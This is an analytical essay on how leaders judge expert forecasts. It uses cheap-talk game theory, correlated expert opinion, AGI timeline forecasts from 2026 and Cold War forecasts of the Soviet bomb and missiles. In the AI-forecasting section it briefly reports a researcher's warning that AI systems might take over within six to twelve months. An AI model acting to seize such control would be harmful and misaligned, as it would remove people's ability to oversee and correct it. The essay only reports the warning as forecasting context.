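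In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023), economists at the University of Toronto and the World Bank, questioned 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at development-bank workshops and offices. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw new results that were better or worse than they expected, and then revised their probabilities. They revised them more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, although the evidence for this was less consistent. The economists calculated that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would think a programme about 9% more effective than an ideal reasoner would, and would put the true effect in a range 31% too narrow.

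Policymakers also started out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and they were more certain despite knowing less about the programmes. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias towards good news among Brazilian officials, but their estimate was imprecise for the larger studies, so the two results may not conflict. In a working paper by the economists Briscese and List, policymakers who learned that a widely used programme had failed in a trial revised their opinion of it, but then wanted fewer trials.

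*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to the position of a leader with a technical adviser. In it, 172 government officials and aid staff chose repeatedly between two hypothetical programmes for raising school enrolment. Each programme came with a study result, and some also had a local expert's recommendation. The government officials would accept a programme whose measured effect was 5.4 percentage points smaller if the expert recommended it. That is more than the median effect on enrolment, 5.1 points, in a collection of 36 real cash-transfer programmes.

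The 5.4-point estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the choices were hypothetical. The officials also had no record of the expert's past calibration, so they were relying on the expert's title. They could, however, compare the advice with a measurement, which Roosevelt could not do in October 1941 because the estimates of the bomb's power came from the same scientists who were advising him.

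## Why leaders cannot easily check a forecast

When Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt in October 1941, the president could not work out for himself how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. A leader in that position can only ask whether the adviser has a reason to slant his answer, whether other experts agree with him, and whether he has been right before. These questions help, but a leader can easily read too much into the replies.

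### An adviser who wants a little more

The standard model of biased advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). An adviser knows something that the leader does not. He can send her any message without penalty, and she cannot verify it. She then makes a decision that affects them both, knowing which way he leans and by how much. In any equilibrium, where neither person could do better by changing only their own behavior, the adviser divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth.

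Suppose the urgency of a rival's weapons programme is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The leader wants her response to equal the urgency, and the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one they wanted.

An adviser who judged urgency to be 0.4 would report 0.5 if the leader believed him, because that would get him the response he wants. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would report 0.6. She cannot trust any exact number he gives, because he would always gain by adding a little.

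A rough message can still inform the leader. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and both people know the cutoff, x, between them. The leader acts at the middle of the range he hears, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". For the adviser to use the words honestly, he must have no preference between these two actions when the urgency is exactly x. He then wants a response of x + 0.1, which must lie halfway between them. So x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

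The two messages therefore mean "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the leader responds at the midpoint of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees urgency of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. He tells the truth because he cannot exaggerate slightly, and calling the situation "high" would get him 0.65, which is much too far.

Without advice, the leader would choose 0.5, and her expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, it falls to about 0.031. Her typical error, the square root of that figure, falls from 0.29 to 0.18.

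*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) includes the general rule that, in this version of the model, N messages are possible only if the adviser's bias is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Three messages need a bias below about 0.083, so an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can send at most two. The table shows the best the leader can do at several levels of bias.

| Adviser's bias | Messages the leader can believe | Leader's expected squared error |
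|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | None that inform her | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 |

At a bias of 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero. The adviser would say "high" whatever he saw, so the leader learns nothing from it. Advice can fail even with a smaller bias. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, that there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the leader ignores him. Neither can do better by changing his behavior alone, since the adviser gains nothing by speaking carefully to a leader who isn't listening, and the leader gains nothing by listening to random advice.

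By the same arithmetic, if the leader let the adviser with a bias of 0.1 decide, she would miss by exactly 0.1 every time. Her squared error would be 0.01, about a third of what it is when she listens to him and then decides herself. Roosevelt's habit of initialling Bush's memos looks less careless in this light. But delegation works only if the bias is small, and the model assumes that the leader knows its size, which real leaders seldom do. It also assumes that the adviser knows the urgency exactly, which no forecaster of a new technology does.

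*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

### When an enthusiast says no

In the worked example, "low" is the more precise message because it covers less than a third of the range. An adviser who leans towards action gives the leader more information when he recommends restraint.

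The political scientist Randall Calvert developed a related argument in 1985. Suppose a leader thinks a proposed weapon has a 75% chance of working and will build it if the chance is above 50%. She could consult a neutral expert who is right 70% of the time. If he says it won't work, her estimate falls to 56% and she builds it anyway, so his advice cannot change her decision. Or she could consult an enthusiast who approves 90% of the weapons that would work and 60% of those that wouldn't. His approval is weak evidence, but his rejection lowers her estimate to 43%, and she cancels the project.

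A rational leader may therefore prefer advisers who share her leanings, and Calvert showed that this can be true even when their advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader of a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. This warning matters most to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes.

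A leader who follows Calvert's reasoning looks much like one who has surrounded herself with flatterers, except that the enthusiasts she consults sometimes say no. If they never do, perhaps because they would lose their access, she learns nothing from their approval. The enthusiast in the example also approves most of the bad weapons, so consulting him catches little more than the worst mistakes.

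### Several experts, one source

A leader who can't judge the science can ask for a second opinion, but its value depends on the second expert's sources.

Suppose a leader thinks a forecast has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She consults an expert who is four times as likely to say "yes" if the forecast is true as if it is false. His "yes" multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. If two more equally reliable experts independently reach the same conclusion, the odds become 64 to 9, or 88%. But if all three are repeating the same report, she has only one piece of evidence and should still be at 31%. She cannot tell these two cases apart just by hearing three experts agree.

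Real cases usually fall in between, because experts who share a source may still check it. If a second expert would spot a false report half the time and always accept a true one, his agreement doubles the odds and raises the leader's estimate from 31% to 47%. The American review of late 1941 was stronger evidence than that kind of check, because its members had not seen the British report.

In November 2026, many forecasts of AI progress moved because of a single report. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises the findings. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index of combined test scores, and from October 2025 they gained about 29. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a margin of error from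 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also concluded that faster growth in compute, the processing power used to train models, could not explain the change. The public version omits the evidence for this. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but called this a guess.

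Lifland and colleagues based their figure of 1.7 times on these numbers. 80% of a gain of 0.9 is about 0.7, which added to 1 gives 1.7. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 with METR's lowest alternative estimate and about 2.5 with the highest.

Other people changed their views too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter article, collected the reactions, including a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. A minister who heard from several of these people separately might think they had become alarmed independently. Much of what had changed their minds was one team's work at one company, although their views were not mere copies, since each already knew a good deal about AI.

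Mowshowitz thought they should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. He put the chance of an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating that possibility as the expected outcome.

### Judging an adviser's record

A long record of past forecasts would help a leader decide how much to trust an adviser, but a short one helps little. Suppose two advisers often say they are "90% certain", and the first is right 90% of the time when he says it, while the second is right 60% of the time. A leader who sees one such forecast come true learns little about which kind of adviser she has, because a success is only 1.5 times as likely from the first as from the second. A failure would tell her more, since it is four times as likely from the second, but she may already have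 built a weapon based on the forecast by the time it fails.

Leaders and their staff offer little protection against overconfident advisers because they are often overconfident themselves. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found overconfidence among national security officials in a large survey, and Vivalt and Coville found it among development officials.

No forecaster has a track record on AGI, because it has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions, as users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have done successfully. But someone who predicts next year's test scores well may be poor at predicting a change without precedent.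 In one long tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion, and there was no way to tell which group's expertise deserved more weight.

### How forecasters date AGI

The simplest method is to survey AI experts, asking them for probabilities or dates. Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a large effect on the answers, and smaller changes of wording can move the median by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. People who work on AI may also be unusually optimistic about it. Sarma and colleagues mention a pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

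Prediction platforms such as Metaculus respond faster to news, but they need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they have to define AGI by concrete tests. These tests are usually easier to pass than the broader idea of AGI is to achieve, so the forecast dates are probably too early for a leader who has the broader idea in mind.

Other forecasters model computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain, and put the median date around 2050. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the forecast date by decades.

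Finally, forecasters extend trends. METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project used this trend to predict when a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that it was unclear what task length would amount to automating programming, or whether any finite length would. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

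The speed-up from AI is also hard to measure. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help. In November, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their speed-up figures, which came from self-reports, might be too high.

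Forecasts made by these different methods have all moved earlier over the past few years.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers: machines better at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Survey of AI researchers: machines better at every occupation | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus users: AGI, by the site's own tests | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
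| Models of computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer data) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI that replaces a company's programmers | Late 2029 (end of 2025) | Mid-2028 (spring 2026) |

A leader in early 2026 could therefore have heard forecasts of 2033 or 2047 from respectable sources, or 2116 for a question about jobs. Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reached very different conclusions. A central dispute is whether developers can reach AGI by making existing kinds of model larger, with modest improvements. People who think they can tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s, while those who think AGI needs new ideas expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, or after 2050.

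Sarma and colleagues trust the direction in which forecast dates have moved much more than any particular year, because the methods differ and nearly all the dates have moved the same way. This is reasonable, but double counting is also most likely here. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. In their own RAND review, they thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, who also commented on Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an article that disagreed with Anthropic's forecast. Exchanging drafts improves the arguments but makes the conclusions less independent. The review also has a more direct link to the companies, because AI models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced most of its text, which human researchers then checked.

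The methods Lifland and colleagues used in November also overlap. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up, the median was February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one extrapolation uses Anthropic's own graph of how much of its research it has automated, another uses the self-reported speed-up, and the main model depends on METR's estimate, which came from Anthropic's data.

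### Forecasts that move in both directions

Individual forecasters have changed their minds more erratically than the table suggests. Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while his group was still writing *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, another member of the team suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". By late 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2030. In August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

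Calvert reasoned that advice carries more information when it goes against the adviser's leaning. Kokotajlo has long expected AGI sooner than most people, so by this reasoning his shift in 2025 to a later date deserved particular attention. Such advice can still be wrong, and anyone who relied on his later date would have been less prepared for what followed.

Policymakers have trouble keeping up with changing forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Less than six weeks later, the group published its forecast of much earlier dates. Senators who remembered only the testimony would not have known how much his views had changed.

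### Do timelines follow the money?

Some critics think AGI forecasts reflect investment more than technology. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a disappointing product eventually exposes ordinary hype, but the promises of "deep hype" are so distant and vague that nobody can test them now. Vagueness helps raise money because investors with different hopes can all support the same idea, and it helps the idea survive because promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. In this account, investors' money makes the vision look credible, and the resulting fear of missing out draws in more money and pushes officials to act before the supposed opportunity closes. Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks deep hype has the political purpose of making regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the proper guardians of the future.

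Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing the most in AI often expect AGI soonest, so their spending is not independent evidence that they are right. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together investing more than $300 billion a year. A company may also spend heavily without believing that AGI is near, to avoid letting a competitor get there first.

The argument is weaker against independent forecasters who give dates. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date while spending on AI was very high and rising, which is hard to explain if timelines simply follow money. *Deep Hype*, a theoretical study of what leading figures in AGI have said, does not test whether forecasts move with funding.

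The AI Futures Project answers critics mainly by publishing its methods and revising its forecasts in public. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group has also graded its own predictions, and in November it tried to explain why its model had given the speed-up METR reported so little chance, without reaching a firm conclusion. People can also soon check a forecast for 2027. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wanted one precise enough to test, with intermediate predictions. It set out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the company's forecast to come true, and thought that outcome unlikely.

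Publishing a method lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but doesn't show whether the data are sound. The critics' worry about money still applies to the data. The group now uses AI companies' revenue as one way to predict progress, and Anthropic, which benefits if investors believe its models are improving quickly, supplied much of the data behind the November forecast. METR's researchers provided an outside check on that data, but their public report omits the evidence on compute, so readers cannot check it.

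## Forecasts of the Soviet bomb and the long-range missile

Until 1949 the American government expected to be the only country with atomic bombs well into the 1950s, but the Soviet Union tested one four years after Hiroshima. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1961, but it had 25 at most. The people who made these forecasts usually understood the weapon well. They were wrong about things outside their field, such as how poor an ore Soviet engineers could use, how much a warhead would weigh, and how hard Soviet leaders would push for these weapons.

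### Three years or twenty

Bush, who had taken the case for the bomb to Roosevelt in 1941, was one of the first officials to ask how long the American lead would last. In September 1944 Roosevelt and British prime minister Winston Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to continue developing it together after the war. Roosevelt did not show the agreement to his advisers, but a conversation with him a few days later alarmed Bush. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, reproduced by Atomic Archive), Bush complained that the only technical representative at the talks had been Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser.

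Bush told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts. At Stimson's urging, Bush and Conant wrote an analysis estimating that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. It proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation that could enter every laboratory, factory and military site. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the analysis to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

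A group of scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory reached the same figure in June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, thought that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration of the bomb to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They considered three things that might make the lead last longer:

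- Secrecy would fail because Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and because American scientists would scatter to universities after the war.
- Control of uranium would fail because Russia covered a fifth of the earth's land and was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. The group did not know how large the Russian deposits were, but thought it very unlikely that so big a country had no large reserves.
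- American industry could produce more and better bombs, but a larger stockpile would not protect cities from a surprise attack.

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the bomb project, told officials in the spring of 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He thought industry would hold them back more than physics. He had built the Pentagon, and he doubted that a country in ruins could create a nuclear industry. As the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves also knew that a secret Anglo-American trust had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Hardly anyone else knew this, so outside experts could not examine the best argument for a long monopoly.

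| Forecaster | Estimate | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3–4 years | 1947–48, if they counted from 1944 |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3–4 years after the first demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves, September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves, October 1945 | 5–20 years | 1950–65 |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
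| Groves, November 1945 | 15–20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Actual test | | 29 August 1949 |

Groves gave three different ranges in three months. They don't quite contradict each other, because each came with its own condition, but anyone who remembered only the numbers would have missed that. Gordin calls this a problem of specification. Forecasters seldom made clear whether they meant scientific knowledge, a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so people could repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 and mean different things.

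Gordin also finds that people with more secret information tended to give longer estimates. Bush and Conant were exceptions, since they knew about as much as anyone except Groves but gave shorter estimates. Access to secrets probably mattered less than what each person thought was the hard part of making a bomb.

The obstacles Groves named were real, and the uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project. Gordin explains the error by pointing to Joseph Stalin, who could starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. The Soviets also had spies inside the American project, which none of the forecasters allowed for. Franck and colleagues were therefore right partly because of their reasoning about physics and geology, and partly because of espionage they did not know about.

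### Byrnes and General Groves

James Byrnes, who became President Harry Truman's secretary of state in July 1945, took his view of Soviet uranium from Groves. In late May, Szilard visited Byrnes to warn him about an arms race. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Byrnes replied, "General Groves tells me there is no uranium in Russia."

Szilard answered that low-grade ore would do. Before the war, companies had mined uranium ore mainly for radium, and only rich deposits were worth mining for that, so nobody had much reason to look for poor ones. Szilard doubted that any American could responsibly rule out large low-grade deposits in Russia. This was the crucial weakness in Groves's forecast, and Szilard, who had worked on uranium since 1939, pointed it out to the future secretary of state in person. The account is Szilard's own, though, and he had every reason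 to remember the argument in his favor.

Byrnes did not change his mind. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he said on 10 October that he was "in closest agreement with the views of General Groves" and intended to plead with Truman not to press for international consultation about the bomb.

Two weeks later Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as secretary of war, told Byrnes that all the scientists agreed the secret would last only five to fifteen years. Franck and colleagues had given a shorter estimate of three or four years. At the same meeting, according to the State Department's record, Byrnes described a visit from Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer wanted to approach Stalin at once. Byrnes had told him that he admired his scientific achievements but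 did not believe he knew the facts of international affairs.

Byrnes was right that skill in physics does not make someone a good judge of diplomacy. But he did not apply the same test to Groves, whose success in building the bomb had not made him an authority on Russian geology or Soviet politics. Oppenheimer's forecasting was no better than Groves's. In 1948 he thought the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he admitted in 1954 had been a bad guess.

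### The calcium at Bitterfeld

From 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, which became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, produced the government's estimates. Most of its analysts on this subject were physicists and engineers, many from the bomb project's intelligence section. In October 1946 they predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that their later estimates became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the "earliest possible date" and mid-1953 as the "most probable."

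The analysts had little direct evidence, because the Soviet police ran the nuclear sites and published nothing about them. So they started with the uranium supply, which seemed measurable. The United States controlled almost all the ore containing 50% or more uranium, while the Soviets had to use ore that often contained 1–2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet supply was small.

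Better evidence came from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical plant there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for calcium that pure on that scale was to extract uranium metal from its ore, and shipping papers later showed rail cars of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

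The analysts calculated that that much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons in the ground, which would have run out in less than four years at that rate. The production and reserve estimates conflicted, and the analysts kept the reserve estimate, which came from geological surveys. In June 1947 they concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly and that, even if it matched the American pace from then on, January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. The Soviets were in fact mining usable deposits in the Urals.

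Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, trusted hard data such as surveys more than reports from agents. He also notes that the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on the Soviet bomb. Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent.

The analysts raised their uranium figures in 1948 but kept their dates. On 1 July 1949, a joint committee of the intelligence agencies still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. A document held by the National Security Archive shows that the committee had evidence of what looked like a finished plutonium extraction plant, but thought the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract. The CIA circulated the mid-1953 date again on 24 August, five days before the test. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* finds that the agency's analysts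 repeated that date on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

### Would a shorter forecast have changed policy?

If Byrnes had believed Bush and Conant's estimate instead of Groves's, he might have been more willing to negotiate while the United States still had something to offer, though the evidence suggests he would not have conceded much.

Stimson did not think American policy should depend on when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly and offering to stop work on the bomb if the Russians and the British did the same. He wrote that whether Russia needed four years or twenty was "not nearly as important" as making sure that it would be a willing partner when it succeeded. Patterson backed him.

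Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the bomb. According to the Department of Energy, most people at its 31 May meeting conceded that the American monopoly could not last long, and industrialists who met the committee estimated the lead in production plants at three to ten years. The committee, whose members included Bush and Conant, nevertheless followed Byrnes and recommended keeping nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements.

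Byrnes also objected that international control required inspection, and American representatives could barely travel in Romania and Bulgaria. He asked Oppenheimer whether inspectors could work freely in the Soviet Union, and Oppenheimer finally admitted that the prospects were poor. This objection applied whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 or 1965. A forecast of an early Soviet bomb could also support trying to prolong the American lead instead of negotiating. Franck and his colleagues wanted international control, but they argued that if it proved impossible, the United States should delay showing the world its bomb to extend its head start.

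The choice was also the Soviet Union's. When the United States proposed international control at the United Nations in 1946, the Soviets insisted that the Americans give up their bombs before inspections began, and the talks failed. Stalin already had his own project, and better terms in 1945 might not have persuaded him to give it up.

The forecast probably mattered more to military preparation. Burr describes the loss of the U.S. atomic monopoly as one of the reasons for NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. The Soviet test also reopened the question of the hydrogen bomb. If officials had expected a test in 1949, they could have settled these matters earlier and with less alarm. The effect is still uncertain, because Truman approved most of the spending only after the Korean War broke out in June 1950.

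### Bush on the long-range rocket

In December 1945, some officers expected that rockets would soon carry atomic bombs between continents. Bush told a Senate committee that month that nobody in the world knew how to build an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles. He said such a rocket would be impossible for many years and that Americans should leave it out of their thinking.

He had good reasons. The best existing rocket was the German V-2, which could carry a one-tonne warhead 320 kilometres. An atomic bomb of 1945 weighed more than four tonnes, and the Soviet Union was about 8,000 kilometres away, so an intercontinental rocket would have to carry over four times the load 25 times as far. It would also have to be much more accurate. V-2s commonly missed by several kilometres, and an error of 2 percent of the distance, about 6 kilometres at the V-2's range, would be 160 kilometres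 at 8,000. A fission bomb that landed that far from a city would not damage it.

From 1946 Bush also headed the Joint Research and Development Board, which coordinated weapons research between the War and Navy departments. That year the Army Air Forces began the MX-774, a small test programme for a long-range rocket, which launched three rockets before it ended in 1949. The Air Force kept funding Snark and Navaho, two winged intercontinental missiles that flew more like aircraft. Snark was in service for two years. Navaho never went into service, though engineers reused its rocket engine.

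Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, argues that long-range missiles had low priority mainly because the bombs of the time were weak and the rockets were hard to build. Earlier historians, writing after Sputnik, had blamed Air Force officers who did not want to give up crewed aircraft. If Gainor is right, Bush was expressing a view that most experts held, and the government would probably have cut the missile work even without him.

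Bush's testimony shows how trust in an adviser can carry over from one subject to another. The senators had good reason to believe him about rockets, because he had been right about the atomic bomb and few of them could judge either subject. He knew what bombs weighed in 1945, but his forecast depended on what they would weigh ten years later. His forecast of "many years" had no end date, so nobody could say when it had expired.

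### A forecast about warheads

A hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its energy from fusing light atoms, can be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb, so missiles could be much less accurate and still destroy their targets. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power. A one-megaton warhead is about 50 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and the cube root of 50 is about 3.7, so a missile that had to land within one mile of its target could now land nearly four miles away and do the same damage.

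The first American hydrogen device, which exploded in November 1952, could not be used as a warhead because it weighed many tons and filled a building. Physicists soon expected to make one light enough for a missile. In the autumn of 1953 Trevor Gardner, an engineer who advised the secretary of the Air Force on research, asked a committee of scientists to review the service's missiles. The committee's chairman was John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the atomic bomb and knew what the weapons laboratories were planning.

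In February 1954, von Neumann's committee judged that the United States could have an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in service around 1960 if the Air Force gave the project exceptional priority and better management. The Air Force had wanted the missile to land within 1,500 feet of its target. The committee thought two or three miles would be enough, so engineers could build a much smaller rocket with simpler guidance.

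Nobody had yet tested a light hydrogen warhead, so the committee based its missile forecast on a prediction that one would work. Weeks later, in March, American tests in the Pacific confirmed that lighter designs worked, and the same month the Air Force decided to give the ICBM a high priority. The missile, Atlas, first flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959, slightly ahead of the forecast. Von Neumann's committee had a better idea than Bush of what the rocket would need to carry, though it did not necessarily know more about rockets.

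Gardner wanted the whole government behind the missile but lacked the authority to order it. He reached Eisenhower through a panel on surprise attack, which the president had asked James Killian of MIT to lead in 1954. In February 1955 the panel recommended making the ICBM a national effort of the highest priority. Gardner and von Neumann briefed the president in July, and in September Eisenhower gave the missile top priority.

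Eisenhower also faced other pressures to speed up the missile. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and in the summer of 1955 two senators on the congressional atomic energy committee urged him to move faster. But the Air Force's request had already been circulating for more than a year. Killian's panel probably affected the timing of the decision most, because it worked for the president and had less to gain from an Air Force missile than the Air Force did. Its members still relied on the same forecasts of warhead weight as von Neumann, so their agreement with him was only partly independent.

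### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American forecasters overestimated the Soviet missile threat. Eisenhower had asked a panel under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the Ford Foundation, to study shelters against nuclear fallout, but the panel widened its study to the whole nuclear balance. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, it warned Eisenhower that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, against which American bombers would be almost defenceless. It proposed about $44 billion of new spending over five years.

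Eisenhower accepted little of this. He had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes, which most of the panel had not, and they showed no sign of a large missile force. He could not explain his calm to the public without revealing the flights, and newspapers soon printed the panel's alarming conclusions.

Intelligence estimates then moved towards the panel's view. In August 1958 American agencies judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. Politicians and journalists began to talk of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. In August 1960 an American satellite sent back the first photographs from space that covered large areas of the Soviet Union. In September 1961, with more of these photographs, the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, between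 a fiftieth and a twentieth of the 500 missiles they had thought possible for that year.

The 1958 estimate concerned what Soviet factories could make. Readers took it as a prediction of what the factories would make, which required a separate judgement about Soviet leaders. In the 1940s American forecasters had underestimated how hard Stalin would push an exhausted economy. In the 1950s they assumed his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, would push as hard as industry allowed, but he was making do with a handful of missiles and waiting for better ones.

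Warhead weight also misled the Americans about Soviet missiles. Soviet engineers designed their first ICBM, the R-7, to carry an early and very heavy hydrogen warhead. That made it powerful enough to put Sputnik into orbit, and many Americans took the launch as proof that the Soviets led in missiles. But the R-7 was a poor weapon because it was so large and took so long to prepare for launch. Gainor considers it much better suited to launching spacecraft, and Russia was still using it for that half a century later.

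The discovery that the missile gap did not exist had little effect on American plans. Kennedy's administration learned within its first year that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than forecast, but still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Support in Congress and the Air Force, and contracts already under way, kept the programme going after the forecast that had helped to justify it proved wrong.

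## The hydrogen bomb: when advisers disagree

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, President Truman had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. His technical advisers mostly agreed about the physics. A committee of leading scientists judged that the United States could probably have the weapon within five years but advised against a crash programme. Other advisers, who thought the odds were about the same, told Truman to go ahead, and on 31 January 1950 he did.

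### Strauss and his allies

Physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", since 1942, but without much urgency. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to commit to it, if necessary, as much money and talent as the first atomic bombs had required. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller began to campaign for the same thing, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

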